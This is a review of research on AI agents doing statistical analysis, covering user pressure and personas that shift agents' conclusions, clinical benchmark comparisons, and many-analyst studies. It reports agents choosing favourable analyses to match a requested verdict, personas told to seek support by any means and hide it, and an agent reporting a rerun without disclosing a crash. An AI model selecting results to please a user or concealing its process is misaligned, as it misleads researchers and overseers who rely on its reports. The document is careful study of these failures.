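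Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis, the estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's usual verdict reversed. A user can also exert pressure by assigning the agent a persona instead of asking for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents personas with different beliefs in four fields, including public health and psychology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with their personas' beliefs. Miao, Pritchard and Zou attribute this mainly to selection among defensible analyses, so a reviewer who checks each analysis separately might find no fault in any of them.

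### Analytical ability and integrity

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether better models resist pressure from users. They distinguished intelligence, which they define as reaching the correct conclusion under a neutral request, from integrity, which means keeping to that conclusion when the user states a preference.

The simulated data cover monthly prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The mergers raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The increases developed gradually, so the correct answer depends partly on which effect is being estimated. The average effect across all departments was 4.17% by the end of the period. A standard regression that averages over all the months after the merger gives 1.8%, which is also defensible.

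Fourteen models from four companies received the data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. The study collected 2,160 responses, including repeated runs and runs on a second version of the data that replaced the hospitals with shops.

Intelligence is the accuracy of the estimates under the neutral request. To measure integrity, Allen and Peterson calculated for each department how much the request to show no increase reduced the average estimate:

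compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

If a model estimates 8% under the neutral request and 2% under pressure, its compliance is 0.75. Integrity is the negative of the average compliance across departments, so a higher score means more resistance.

The most accurate models tended to have the lowest integrity. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to find no effect. Newer models were more accurate than older ones but also more compliant. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models can analyse the data in more ways and are better at inferring what the user wants, which both make it easier to produce the requested answer.

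The integrity measure divides by the neutral estimate, which will be close to zero for an accurate model in the three of six departments where the true effect is zero. A trivial change there can give a huge ratio. For instance, a change from 0.2% to −0.2% counts as a compliance of 2, far more than a fall from 8% to 2%. The measure could make accurate models look less stable than they are. The overall estimates do not have this problem, and they fell sharply for the four models. The evidence that these models respond to pressure is therefore better than the evidence for a general trade-off, which rests on 14 models and an unstable ratio.

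It is also debatable whether the models did anything wrong. "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" could be a request for the best case for one side, and an expert hired by a lawyer might respond by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could adjust its presentation but should leave the estimates alone. This is convincing when an estimate moves to zero, because the mergers did raise prices. It is less convincing when an estimate moves from 4.17% to 1.8% and the model reports which quantity it estimated, because the move could reflect a change of estimand.

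### Changes of fact and changes of tone

Balani and Panda studied only the last step, where a model explains existing results. They wrote four summaries of a study. One described a real effect, one an apparent effect explained by a confounding variable, one a convincing null result from a large sample, and one a study with too few observations to support a conclusion. Each summary came with one of four instructions: to describe the results neutrally, to be honest, to be brutally critical, or to make the strongest case that the findings matter. They never asked for a false statement.

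The model answered each combination 30 times, giving 480 responses. A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation and distinguished changes in the factual conclusion from changes in tone alone. The table shows the percentage of responses with a changed factual conclusion.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Strongest case | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
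| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Confounded effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convincing null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Too few observations | 3 | 13 | 100 | 70 |

Under the critical instruction, the model treated the numbers for the real effect as suspect, for example because the effects were too similar across tasks, but did not deny them. The 100% result for the small study is more surprising. The user wanted a positive finding, and most responses correctly declined to claim one, but then described the result as a clean null, although 24 observations cannot distinguish a true null from an effect that the study missed. This error went against the user's wishes, so sycophancy does not explain it well.

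The instructions changed the tone of responses more often than the facts they reported. The instruction to be critical changed the tone of at least 83% of responses for every summary. The request for the strongest case changed the tone of 90% of responses about the convincing null but only 13% of those about the confounded effect, probably because the latter's summary stated plainly that the result failed a check.

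Balani and Panda conclude that factual errors are concentrated in the two combinations with error rates of 97% and 100%. These account for about two thirds of the errors. Most of the rest come from the critical instruction with the small study, where the rate was 70%. Factual errors therefore seem to be a risk under pressure in either direction when a study has too few observations.

The judge's labels do not clearly separate changes of fact from changes of tone. For the real effect under the critical instruction, the judge found that 97% of responses changed the factual conclusion and that 100% changed only the tone, even though the second label was supposed to mean that the conclusion had stayed the same. The study also has only one summary of each kind, so the 30 responses show how consistently the model reacts to one text, not how it would react to other small studies. Balani and Panda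 do not name the model, which makes the results hard to compare with those for other agents.

### Whether the agents intend to mislead

A study could establish intent only by showing that an agent represented a result as unsupported and reported it anyway to create a false belief. These experiments measure behaviour, most of which has a simpler explanation. Luo and colleagues looked for deliberate misuse of metrics and found an effect of prompt order instead. The preference for high test scores appeared because the developers had given the scoring step access to those scores.

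The refusals in the study by Asher and colleagues are more relevant to intent because they show that the agents could classify a search for significance as misconduct. The later searches were therefore not due to ignorance of the rule. But an agent might not recognise the same search when it is described differently, just as models can sometimes state the conditions of a statistical test correctly and still apply the test wrongly. The estimates would look the same whether the agent failed to recognise the search or recognised it and went ahead.

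An agent's own account is weak evidence of how it chose its analysis, whether it says "I chose this model before looking at the results" or confesses to p-hacking. GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search and still selected significant results more often. *Beyond fabrication* also cites experiments in which models gave reasoning that did not match the process behind their answers, even though they had no incentive to deceive.

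## Clinical datasets: language-model analyses against statisticians'

Medical researchers have tested language models by having them analyze real clinical data and comparing the results with those of a statistician or a published study. Most of these comparisons check the numbers but not the methods, so they can miss a mistake made in both analyses.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

Ordak (2023), in *ChatGPT's Skills in Statistical Analysis Using the Example of Allergology*, put 40 questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and marked half of the answers correct. Most of the questions were about which test suits a given study, and ChatGPT often ignored the sample size or the type of variable. One question concerned 50 patients who had rated their cough as weak, moderate or strong on five occasions. ChatGPT first recommended an analysis of variance, which is meant for numerical measurements. Its second answer rejected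 a chi-squared test because that test needs independent observations, but its third recommended it. The marking was strict in places. Ordak marked ChatGPT's choice of correlation coefficient for one study as wrong because the study had only 16 patients, although a small sample does not by itself rule out any of the usual coefficients.

Later versions of ChatGPT could run Python. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4.0's data analytic proficiency in epidemiological studies*, compared ChatGPT-4 with the statistics packages SAS, SPSS and R on survey data from 9,317 people in China. Two researchers graded how well the results matched, and both chose "highly consistent" for descriptive statistics and "consistent" for regression. ChatGPT needed specific instructions about which analysis to run, so the study mainly tested whether it could carry out a chosen method. The survey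 had sampled people in clusters. If all four programs had ignored the clustering, their results would still have agreed, but their standard errors would probably have been too small.

In *ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics*, Ruta, Gaidici and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could also choose the method. They asked it eight questions about data from 2,740 hospital patients, running each question ten times at each of three levels of prompt detail. ChatGPT gave the expected test statistic and p-value in 32.5% of trials with a basic prompt. Instructions for cleaning the data and checking assumptions raised this to 81.3%, and naming a suitable test raised it to 92.5%.

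Some of the failures under the basic prompt are debatable. ChatGPT chose the expected test in all ten chi-squared trials but left on Python's default correction for small samples, which moved the result by more than the permitted 1%. In all ten trials that compared hospital charges between men and women, it chose something other than the expected t-test. Hospital charges are usually skewed, so a rank-based test could have been defensible.

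### What agreement on a score can show

Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues (2024) reported the most favourable early result in *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*. They gave four published datasets to ChatGPT Advanced Data Analysis, a 2023 feature that let GPT-4 run code, and asked it to build the best prediction model it could. A data scientist then rebuilt the best published model for each dataset, because the original studies had not released predictions for individual patients. The table shows the AUROC on the test set.

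| Prediction | ChatGPT | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of a rare hormone-producing tumour | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Hereditary hearing loss | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared the models on five measures per dataset and found no significant difference (p ≥ 0.072). They withheld the test outcomes from ChatGPT, so it could not have tuned its models on them. The scores are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT's models could predict outcomes in these test sets.

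They are weaker evidence that the two sets of models are equally good, because a study can also miss a real difference. The confidence interval for ChatGPT's hearing-loss model runs from 0.726 to 0.817, which is wide enough to allow a difference that would matter. The scores also show little about how ChatGPT worked. It used no validation set for two of the four models. The researchers supplied the split between training and test data, so the study did not test whether ChatGPT could make a valid one. If a dataset had contained a variable recorded after the moment of prediction, as in LeakBench's hospital data, both models could have used it, and both scores would then have been too high.

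The oesophageal-cancer results contain a problem that the comparison could not reveal. At the risk threshold used in the study, ChatGPT's model found only 45.7% of the people with cancer or a precancerous lesion, and the data scientist's found 49.7%. The original study reported 94.5%. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say they chose thresholds by Youden's criterion, which maximises the sum of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate). ChatGPT's model had a sensitivity of 0.457 and a specificity of 0.995. If no threshold gave a higher sum on these data, the AUROC could be at most

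1 − (1 − J)² / 2, where J = 0.457 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.452,

which is 0.85. The reported AUROC is 0.979, so a much better threshold must exist. The researchers scored both models in the same way, so the two results agree closely and both make the models look far worse at finding cancer than they need to be.

### Meta-analyses of hip surgery

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, and a multilevel meta-analysis also accounts for studies that contribute more than one result. *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* (Ramadanov, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) used data tables from seven published meta-analyses of hip conditions and surgery. GPT-5 and a statistician received the same tables and instructions about the statistical model.

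For the 23 continuous outcomes, such as pain scores, the median relative difference between the two pooled estimates was 8.62%. The difference exceeded 25% for ten outcomes, all from three of the seven meta-analyses. In the other four, the median difference was 3.9%. Ramadanov and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement as close and the larger deviations as few. The table gives some of the pooled estimates with their 95% confidence intervals.

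| Outcome | Statistician | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hip function after surgery (0–100) | 84.47 (82.34 to 86.60) | 84.15 (83.38 to 84.92) |
| Traction time during surgery | 55.9 (39.04 to 72.76) | 53.30 (52.22 to 54.38) |
| Hip function 2.5–10 years later (0–100) | 81.14 (77.72 to 84.56) | 6.33 (4.30 to 8.36) |
| Pelvic tilt before surgery | 8.13 (5.40 to 10.86) | 10.38 (9.48 to 11.27) |
| Pelvic tilt after surgery | 6.81 (3.38 to 10.23) | 10.38 (9.48 to 11.27) |
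| Change in pelvic tilt | 0.81 (−0.64 to 2.27) | 10.38 (9.48 to 11.27) |

ChatGPT gave the same estimate, 10.38, and the same interval for pelvic tilt before surgery, after surgery and for the change between them. These cannot all be correct, because a tilt of 10.38 both before and after would mean no change. ChatGPT also returned 6.33 for three different measures of long-term hip function, for which the statistician's estimates were between 78 and 88. It probably analysed the same wrong column each time. Ramadanov and colleagues attribute the large deviations to faults in the input, such as mismatched scales. This may be partly right, but the statistician worked from the same tables.

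ChatGPT's confidence intervals were also much too narrow, even where its estimates were close. For traction time, its interval was about one sixteenth as wide as the statistician's. ChatGPT calculated that the true traction times varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 11. Under the random-effects model it was told to use, this variation alone would give a margin of error of about 1.96 × 11 / √k for k independent studies. ChatGPT's margin was 1.08, which would require about 400 studies, so it probably left the variation between studies out of the interval.

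The formal measures of agreement covered the estimates and the variation between studies, but not the width of the intervals or the conclusions about significance. For four outcomes, ChatGPT's pooled estimate was within 9% of the statistician's, but the statistician found a significant difference between types of surgery and ChatGPT did not.

### Twelve years of eye-clinic data

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked the code as well as the results. They used public data from *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti–Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020), a study of patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The patients received injections to slow neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Wu and colleagues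 describe the 7,802 cases both as patients and as eyes, and the counts are equal because the study included only the first eye treated in each patient.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues ran it in three modes: Chat, which cannot run scripts by itself; Code, which writes and runs them on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its own approach. They used three kinds of prompt:

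- **Prompt A** supplied the data and asked for two research questions.
- **Prompt B** defined three outcomes and asked the agent to write an analysis plan and carry it out.
- **Prompt C** supplied a plan that the researchers had written from the published methods.

Each combination of mode and prompt had three runs, for a total of 27. The agent received neither the original article nor its code.

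The nine runs with prompt A produced 18 research questions. Two graders scored them on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. The more novel questions tended to be less feasible. For example, the agent proposed to study ethnic disparities, but the data lacked the variables needed to explain them.

### Hazard ratios and concordance

The other 18 runs analysed three outcomes: the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart, how long it kept that level, and the time until it fell to 35 letters or fewer. Some eyes had not reached an outcome by the end of the study. The Kaplan–Meier method can still include these eyes because it counts each eye only while it is under observation. It estimates the share of eyes that have not yet reached the outcome at each time.

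To measure how patient characteristics relate to an outcome, the original study used Cox regression. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among the eyes that have not yet had it. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard and the x values are characteristics such as age. The hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in x₁ is exp(β₁). In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for reaching 70 letters was 1.434 per five letters of initial vision. At any moment, an eye that started five letters better was therefore reaching the target at a rate 43% higher, with the other characteristics equal. The formula has no t inside the exponential, so the ratio has to stay the same throughout follow-up. This is the *proportional hazards* assumption.

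*Concordance* measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event first, counting only pairs where that order is known. As with AUROC, 0.5 is the score expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect. The reference value was 0.749.

### Correct cohorts and correct hazard ratios

One of the 18 runs failed completely. The others agreed closely on the median times, which were about 2.0, 0.5 and 8.7 years for the three outcomes. Wu and colleagues conclude that Kaplan–Meier estimation may be a dependable step, which is plausible because it involves fewer choices than Cox regression. But *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy*, the summary published with the data, gives 2.9, 1.1 and 8.7 years. The differences in the first two medians are too large to be due to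 rounding. Wu and colleagues do not explain them, but they may come from a different definition or an earlier version of the analysis.

The Cox results varied much more. The table counts the runs that matched the reference on the first outcome.

| | Agent wrote the plan (prompt B) | Agent received the plan (prompt C) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 9 | 8 |
| Correct cohort of 5,978 eyes | 2 | 7 |
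| Hazard ratio within 1% of the reference | 7 | 4 |
| Both correct | 1 | 4 |

These counts treat a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter as correct. Five runs used single letters instead of the usual five-letter steps, which Wu and colleagues count as a lack of clinical judgement. The two forms are equivalent, since 1.075⁵ = 1.44, so using single letters is defensible as long as the report states the unit.

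Seven of the nine runs with prompt B included 5,794 eyes, 184 too few. Wu and colleagues trace this to a strict inequality in the code. Losing 3% of the cohort barely changed the hazard ratio here, but the same error could matter more in a study with many patients at the cut-off. All six Chat and Code runs made this mistake, so rerunning the agent in the same mode and comparing the answers would not have exposed it.

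In separate sessions without the data, Claude could state the published cohort size of 5,978 and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of web search. In its analysis, it still reported the 5,794 eyes that its code produced. This suggests that it calculated its results rather than recalling them, but it did not question the code when its count differed from the published one.

### A variable the plan excluded

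The plan in prompt C included the cohort boundaries, and seven of the eight completed runs then had the right cohort. Wu and colleagues report that all eight did, but their table lists 5,809 eyes for one Cowork run. The hazard ratios became less accurate because the agent often included the number of injections in the Cox formula, although the plan excluded it and gave the reason. In four runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.219 and 1.264.

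The number of injections builds up during follow-up and depends partly on how the eye is responding. Adjusting for it can therefore remove part of the association that the analysis is meant to estimate. With the lowest figure, the estimated increase in the rate fell by about half, from 43% to 22%. Wu and colleagues describe this as a bias of 15%, since 1.219 is 15% below 1.434.

The article is not entirely clear about this variable. According to the text, the plan excluded it from the formula, but it is described in a note to the results table as a required variable that the agents failed to model as changing over time. Some runs that included it also had a hazard ratio close to the reference. The distorted estimates in the other four runs are therefore better evidence of an error than the variable's presence.

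### Good plans and faulty code

All nine plans that the agent wrote for prompt B named suitable methods, including Kaplan–Meier estimation and Cox regression. The quality of a plan did not predict the quality of its code. One of the two best plans called for modeling initial vision in steps of five letters, but the agent's script divided vision into categories and crashed. The agent then reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The other top plan excluded the number of injections, but the script included it, and the hazard ratio was 1.329. The only prompt B run with both a correct cohort and a correct hazard ratio came from the least specific plan.

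Nine plans are too few to show that better planning does not help, and the cohorts improved under prompt C, which suggests that an explicit rule can prevent a particular error. But the results show that a reviewer who approves a plan still has to compare it with the code. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model's text and code come from functionally distinct processes, but they did not test this.

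### From faulty code to a confident conclusion

One Cowork run with prompt C shows how a coding error can reach the conclusion:

1. The agent wrote its analysis in Python, although the reference used R.
2. Its code divided each eye's follow-up into too many intervals, which gave 83,088 rows instead of 35,949.
3. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.
4. For the second outcome, the direction of the hazard ratio was reversed, so that eyes with better initial vision appeared to lose good vision sooner.
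5. The agent's summary called this association paradoxical and presented it as a finding.

Wu and colleagues say that nobody could have detected the inflated concordance from the output alone. A user would probably have taken the higher value as a sign of a better model. The reversed effect was easier to notice, because patients who start with better vision would not be expected to lose it sooner. The agent recognised that the result was odd but did not look for a bug.

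A clinician rated eight of the 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory and found a minor problem in seven and serious problems in two. One of those two, from a Cowork run with prompt B, included the claim that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach 70 letters. The original study had found no such effect. The summary contained this claim even though the run's headline estimate, the hazard ratio for initial vision, was almost exactly right.

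### Eleven error patterns

Wu and colleagues sort the errors into eleven patterns and suggest a check for each. The table groups them by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | Error pattern | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The same omissions in every repeat | Compare plans from different modes |
| Plan | Vague wording, such as "may be used" | Write firm instructions |
| Code | Script departs from the plan | Compare the model formula with the plan |
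| Code | Wrong cohort boundary | State whether the boundary value is included |
| Code | Bias after a change of programming language | Specify the language and check the row count |
| Code | Poor clinical judgement about variables | Explain exclusions and check the formula |
| Code | No check of the model's assumptions | Require the checks in the plan |
| Results text | Undisclosed rerun after a crash | Match the summary to the script's log |
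| Results text | Biased result passed on as a finding | Have an expert review the effect's direction |
| Interpretation | Clinical claim without support | Compare the claim with the statistical output |
| Interpretation | Plausible story for a paradoxical result | Ask whether the result makes biological sense |

The advice to explain exclusions is unlikely to be enough, because the plan in prompt C already explained why the agent should leave out the number of injections. Checking the formula would have caught that error. The patterns come from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the list probably misses many data-preparation errors.

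### Problems in the reference analysis

Wu and colleagues tested the reference analysis and found that several variables, including initial vision, violated the proportional hazards assumption. The hazard ratio of 1.434, against which every run was judged, therefore averages an effect that changes during follow-up. An agent that modelled the change properly would have reported different ratios for different periods and would not have matched the reference. However, with almost 6,000 eyes, even departures too small to matter can be statistically significant, so the size of the change is more informative than the p-value.

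The original R code also did not adjust for patient-level clustering. This was probably less serious, since each patient contributed only one eye. The data table has several rows per eye, but they cover separate periods, so the model does not count any patient twice at any one time.

Wu and colleagues say that the agents "blindly replicated" the unclustered model. But the agents had not seen the original code, so those that wrote their own plans omitted the adjustment for clustering independently. The runs with prompt C followed a plan based on the published methods. Comparing hazard ratios would not have revealed the omission in either case, because the usual adjustment changes the standard errors but not the hazard ratios.

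### Diagnostics on request

None of the original runs tested the proportional hazards assumption behind the basic method they used, and only one mentioned it. Yet all nine of the agent's own plans proposed a more advanced method for competing risks, such as patients stopping treatment before their vision declines.

Wu and colleagues later asked the agent to run diagnostics and fix any violations. They report success in 17 of 18 runs. The results section gives this figure for variance inflation factors, which measure how much the overlap between variables increases the uncertainty of an estimate, but the discussion gives it for tests of proportional hazards. These statements could both be true if 17 runs completed each check, but the main text does not make this clear. The safest reading is that the agent ran at least one of the two checks in 17 runs.

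The two checks detect different problems. The variance inflation factor for a variable is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other variables predict. Wu and colleagues found moderate overlap between the drug regimen and the period of treatment. This overlap makes it harder to separate a drug's effect from other changes in care over the years, which is a reason to doubt the claim about aflibercept. The variance inflation factor does not show whether a hazard ratio stays constant over time.

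Running a diagnostic is also easier than responding to it correctly. Wu and colleagues say that two Code runs resolved the violations of proportional hazards without being asked, but they also say that the prompt included an instruction to resolve violations. The results show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually run a standard check when someone else named it. A clinician who does not know that Cox regression assumes proportional hazards would be unlikely to ask for the check.

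## How agents' errors and choices compare with those of human analysts

The clinical studies compared agents with one statistician or one published article. But human analysts also make silent errors, and competent ones often disagree, so a mismatch with a single human analysis does not show that agents do worse than people.

### The human record

The survey of data leakage that Roth cites had found 648 affected papers by mid-2024. That is a count of known cases, so it does not show what share of all machine-learning papers have leakage.

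Studies of how people interpret p-values do report how many people were tested, so error rates can be calculated. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) describes a test in which Haller and Krauss (2002) gave psychology students and teachers the result of a t-test with p = 0.01 and six statements about it, all of them false. All 44 students failed to recognise that every statement was false, as did 35 of the 39 teachers who did not teach statistics and 24 of the 30 who did.

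Many-analyst studies measure disagreement between teams. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). In a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues report that 8 of 72 teams concluded that it does.

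Bertran and colleagues say that such disagreements do not come from error. Many probably come from defensible choices, but the spread of results cannot show this, because an invalid analysis can give an estimate anywhere in the range.

These figures are not directly comparable with agents' error rates. The 648 papers had usually passed peer review, and other authors may have fixed their leaks before publishing. The 10 leaks in 10 runs on LeakBench came from a task designed to contain forbidden variables. The psychologists answered a quiz and did not analyse data. The disagreement among the 29 teams does not give an error rate either, because nobody has established which teams, if any, were wrong.

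### Specifications, estimates and methods

Alizadeh and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving agents the same task as the 73 teams. The data combined survey answers from several countries with immigration figures for each country and year. The survey asked about six areas of social policy, such as jobs, housing and health care. Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5) each completed 20 separate runs, from the analysis plan to the written conclusion. The table compares these runs with 20 teams drawn at random from the 73. The last row instead covers 72 teams. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages.

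| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Fewest and most per team or run | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Verdict that the hypothesis is supported | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

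The human teams, Claude Code and Codex reached similar verdicts. Claude Code ran about three times as many specifications as the others, partly because it went beyond its own plans, which each implied about 20. The human teams also exceeded their plans, running 1.8 times as many specifications as planned because they added checks that the plans did not mention. Codex roughly kept to its plans on average.

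The agents' estimates were also close to the human analysts'. For jobs, unemployment and income differences, Alizadeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the human distribution and either agent's. Claude Code's estimates were less spread out than the human ones for housing, health and a scale combining all the policies, and Codex's differed for old-age support and the combined scale. Published results may partly explain the agreement, because the agents could search the web, where the original article on this hypothesis and the 73-team study are both available.

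The groups differed more in their methods. This table shows the percentage of teams or runs that made each choice at least once.

| Choice | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects, which remove constant differences between countries and changes common to all of them | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Multilevel model by country and year | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the 13 countries in the original article | 25 | 50 | 30 |
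| Eastern European countries included | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same immigration figure, so the analysis has to allow for clustering. Agents rarely use multilevel models to do this, but that is not itself an error, because clustered standard errors are another way to do it.

Claude Code also included both the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly flow of new arrivals in its main regression, which none of the 342 human specifications did. Each coefficient therefore estimates the association with one measure while holding the other constant. This choice is defensible if the report explains it, but the coefficients are not directly comparable with those of the human teams, which estimate a different quantity.

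### Verdicts when the user wants support

The table gives the results of the experiment in which Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis.

| | Significant negative estimates | Runs with the verdict "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral request | 19% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, request for support | 26% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral request | 23% | 3 of 20 |
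| Codex, request for support | 25% | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts expressing support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. A one-sided report required little change in the estimates, because an average run under the neutral request already had 53 specifications, about ten of which (19%) showed a significant negative effect. Codex had about four such results per run and rarely changed its verdict, so the availability of favourable results does not fully explain the difference between the agents.

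Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what counts as support, such as significant negative effects for at least four of the six policies. Under the neutral request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule. Under the request for support, 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support.

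This explanation is incomplete. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it, and probably all eight did. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. Having a rule in the plan therefore gave little or no protection. The agent seems to have written easier rules or ignored the ones it had, as only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. As in the eye-clinic study, a good plan helps only if someone checks the finished work against it.

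The request may also have lowered the quality of the statistics. Claude Code's use of clustered standard errors fell from 36% to 20%. Unless the statistical models accounted in some other way for similarity among observations from the same country, some of the new significant results may come from an invalid method as well as from selection.

The 90% cannot be compared with a human figure because nobody gave the 73 teams this instruction. Prior beliefs can be compared. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and compared them with human teams who held anti-immigration views. These teams' estimates averaged −0.013 standard deviations, against −0.001 for neutral teams. Each agent's average went from −0.008 to −0.007, so the stated belief had no visible effect. The human difference is also small, and 2 of 24 teams supported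 the hypothesis in both groups.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou, by contrast, found that agents with different personas often reached opposite conclusions. The effect of a stated belief may therefore depend on the task or on how strongly the prompt expresses it.

### Disagreement that survives an audit

Agents might disagree because some of their analyses are invalid. Bertran and colleagues tested this by having another model audit every run. Their agents used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models from the Qwen3 family. Each analysed three datasets:

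- the red-card data from the study of 29 teams;
- a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down;
- American election surveys, to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology better.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each dataset, so the agents could not disagree by estimating different quantities. They also gave the agents five personas. One was neutral, one was sceptical, and one was convinced that the hypothesis was true. The fourth was told to search for the most favourable defensible specification, and the fifth was told to do so by any means and not to mention this instruction in its report.

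The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the whole trace, scored the analysis against a rubric and looked for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It approved 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. The table shows the percentage it rejected.

| Agent's model | Neutral persona | Support at any cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 32 |
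| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 84 |
| All four | 23 | 57 |

Results still varied among the approved runs, and their estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. The proportion of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended on the model and the persona. The gap between the sceptical persona and the one that wanted support at any cost was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. This gap was smaller among approved runs but did not disappear. The sceptical and convinced personas differed much less, which fits the weak effect of stated beliefs in the immigration study.

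The large gap for the programming trial is surprising, because Asher and colleagues found that randomised experiments leave agents less room to search for significance. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect the strength of the underlying effects. If the trial's result is close to the significance threshold, a small change in method could reverse the conclusion even in a simple design.

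The audit also has weaknesses. It approved 43% of the runs that had instructions to find support by any means. Some of those runs may have contained a valid analysis, but in others the auditor may have missed a search for supportive results. Sonnet also audited its own runs, so its low rejection rate under the neutral persona could reflect better work or leniency towards a familiar style. In a few cases, an agent confused the direction of the hypothesis, and the auditor did not reliably notice. Bertran and colleagues used a simple program that checked the sign of the estimate to correct these verdicts, which made up less than 1% of the total.

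The study did not run its auditor on the reports of the 29 human teams, so it gives no human rejection rate to compare with the agents' 23%. It did give agents one team's documented specification and let them make the remaining choices themselves. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, so for that specification, the undocumented choices made little difference.

### Accuracy on the same tasks

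*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on 239 questions from DiscoveryBench, a benchmark based on real research. Two experienced postgraduate analysts each answered half of the questions, taking about an hour per question. Their answers matched the answer key 66.5% of the time, compared with 23.0% to 35.6% for five models with various prompts.

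The models date from 2024 and January 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The human score is more useful because it shows how often experienced analysts' answers can differ from an answer key. The 80 human answers that did not match the key probably include both errors and defensible alternatives. An agent that scores 65% on such a benchmark could therefore be about as accurate as a person.

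People may also do better because they know things that are not in the table. Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to demonstrate this in *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?* They simulated 2,000 home-insurance policies in which next year's losses depended heavily on the condition of the roof, which appeared only in an aerial image of each house. They scored predictions with a normalised Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking of the policies by loss and 1 for a perfect one.

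| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Table only | 0.382 |
| Table and roof condition as read from the images by GPT-4o-mini | 0.727 |
| Table and true roof condition | 0.831 |
| True roof condition and the exact formula behind the simulation | 0.838 |

The researchers fitted the same type of model, a random forest, with and without the roof information. No agent or human analyst took part, although the paper presents the first row as the agent's performance and the next two as what a human data scientist could achieve. The results show that ignoring the images makes predictions worse, but not that agents ignore them or that people use them. Because the second row relies on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, it suggests that an agent could recover most of the missing information if it opened the images.

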